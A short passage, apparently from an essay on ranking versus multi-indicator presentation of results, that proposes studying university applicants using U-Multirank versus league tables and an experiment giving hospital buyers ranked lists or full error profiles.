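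Universities would be a good place to look for better evidence. From 2014, U-Multirank, a project with European Commission funding, graded universities on many separate indicators without ranking them overall, while newspapers and other publishers continued to produce league tables. Comparing applicants who used one or the other could show whether people weigh separate grades against their own priorities or simply add them up.

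Researchers could test this more directly by asking hospital buyers to rate how bad each kind of error would be for them, then giving some buyers a total order and others a front with full profiles. The better format would be the one that more often led buyers to the system whose errors were least bad overall by their own ratings. Researchers should also record how many buyers give up without choosing, because unranked results carry that risk and measures of coverage and stability can't detect it.
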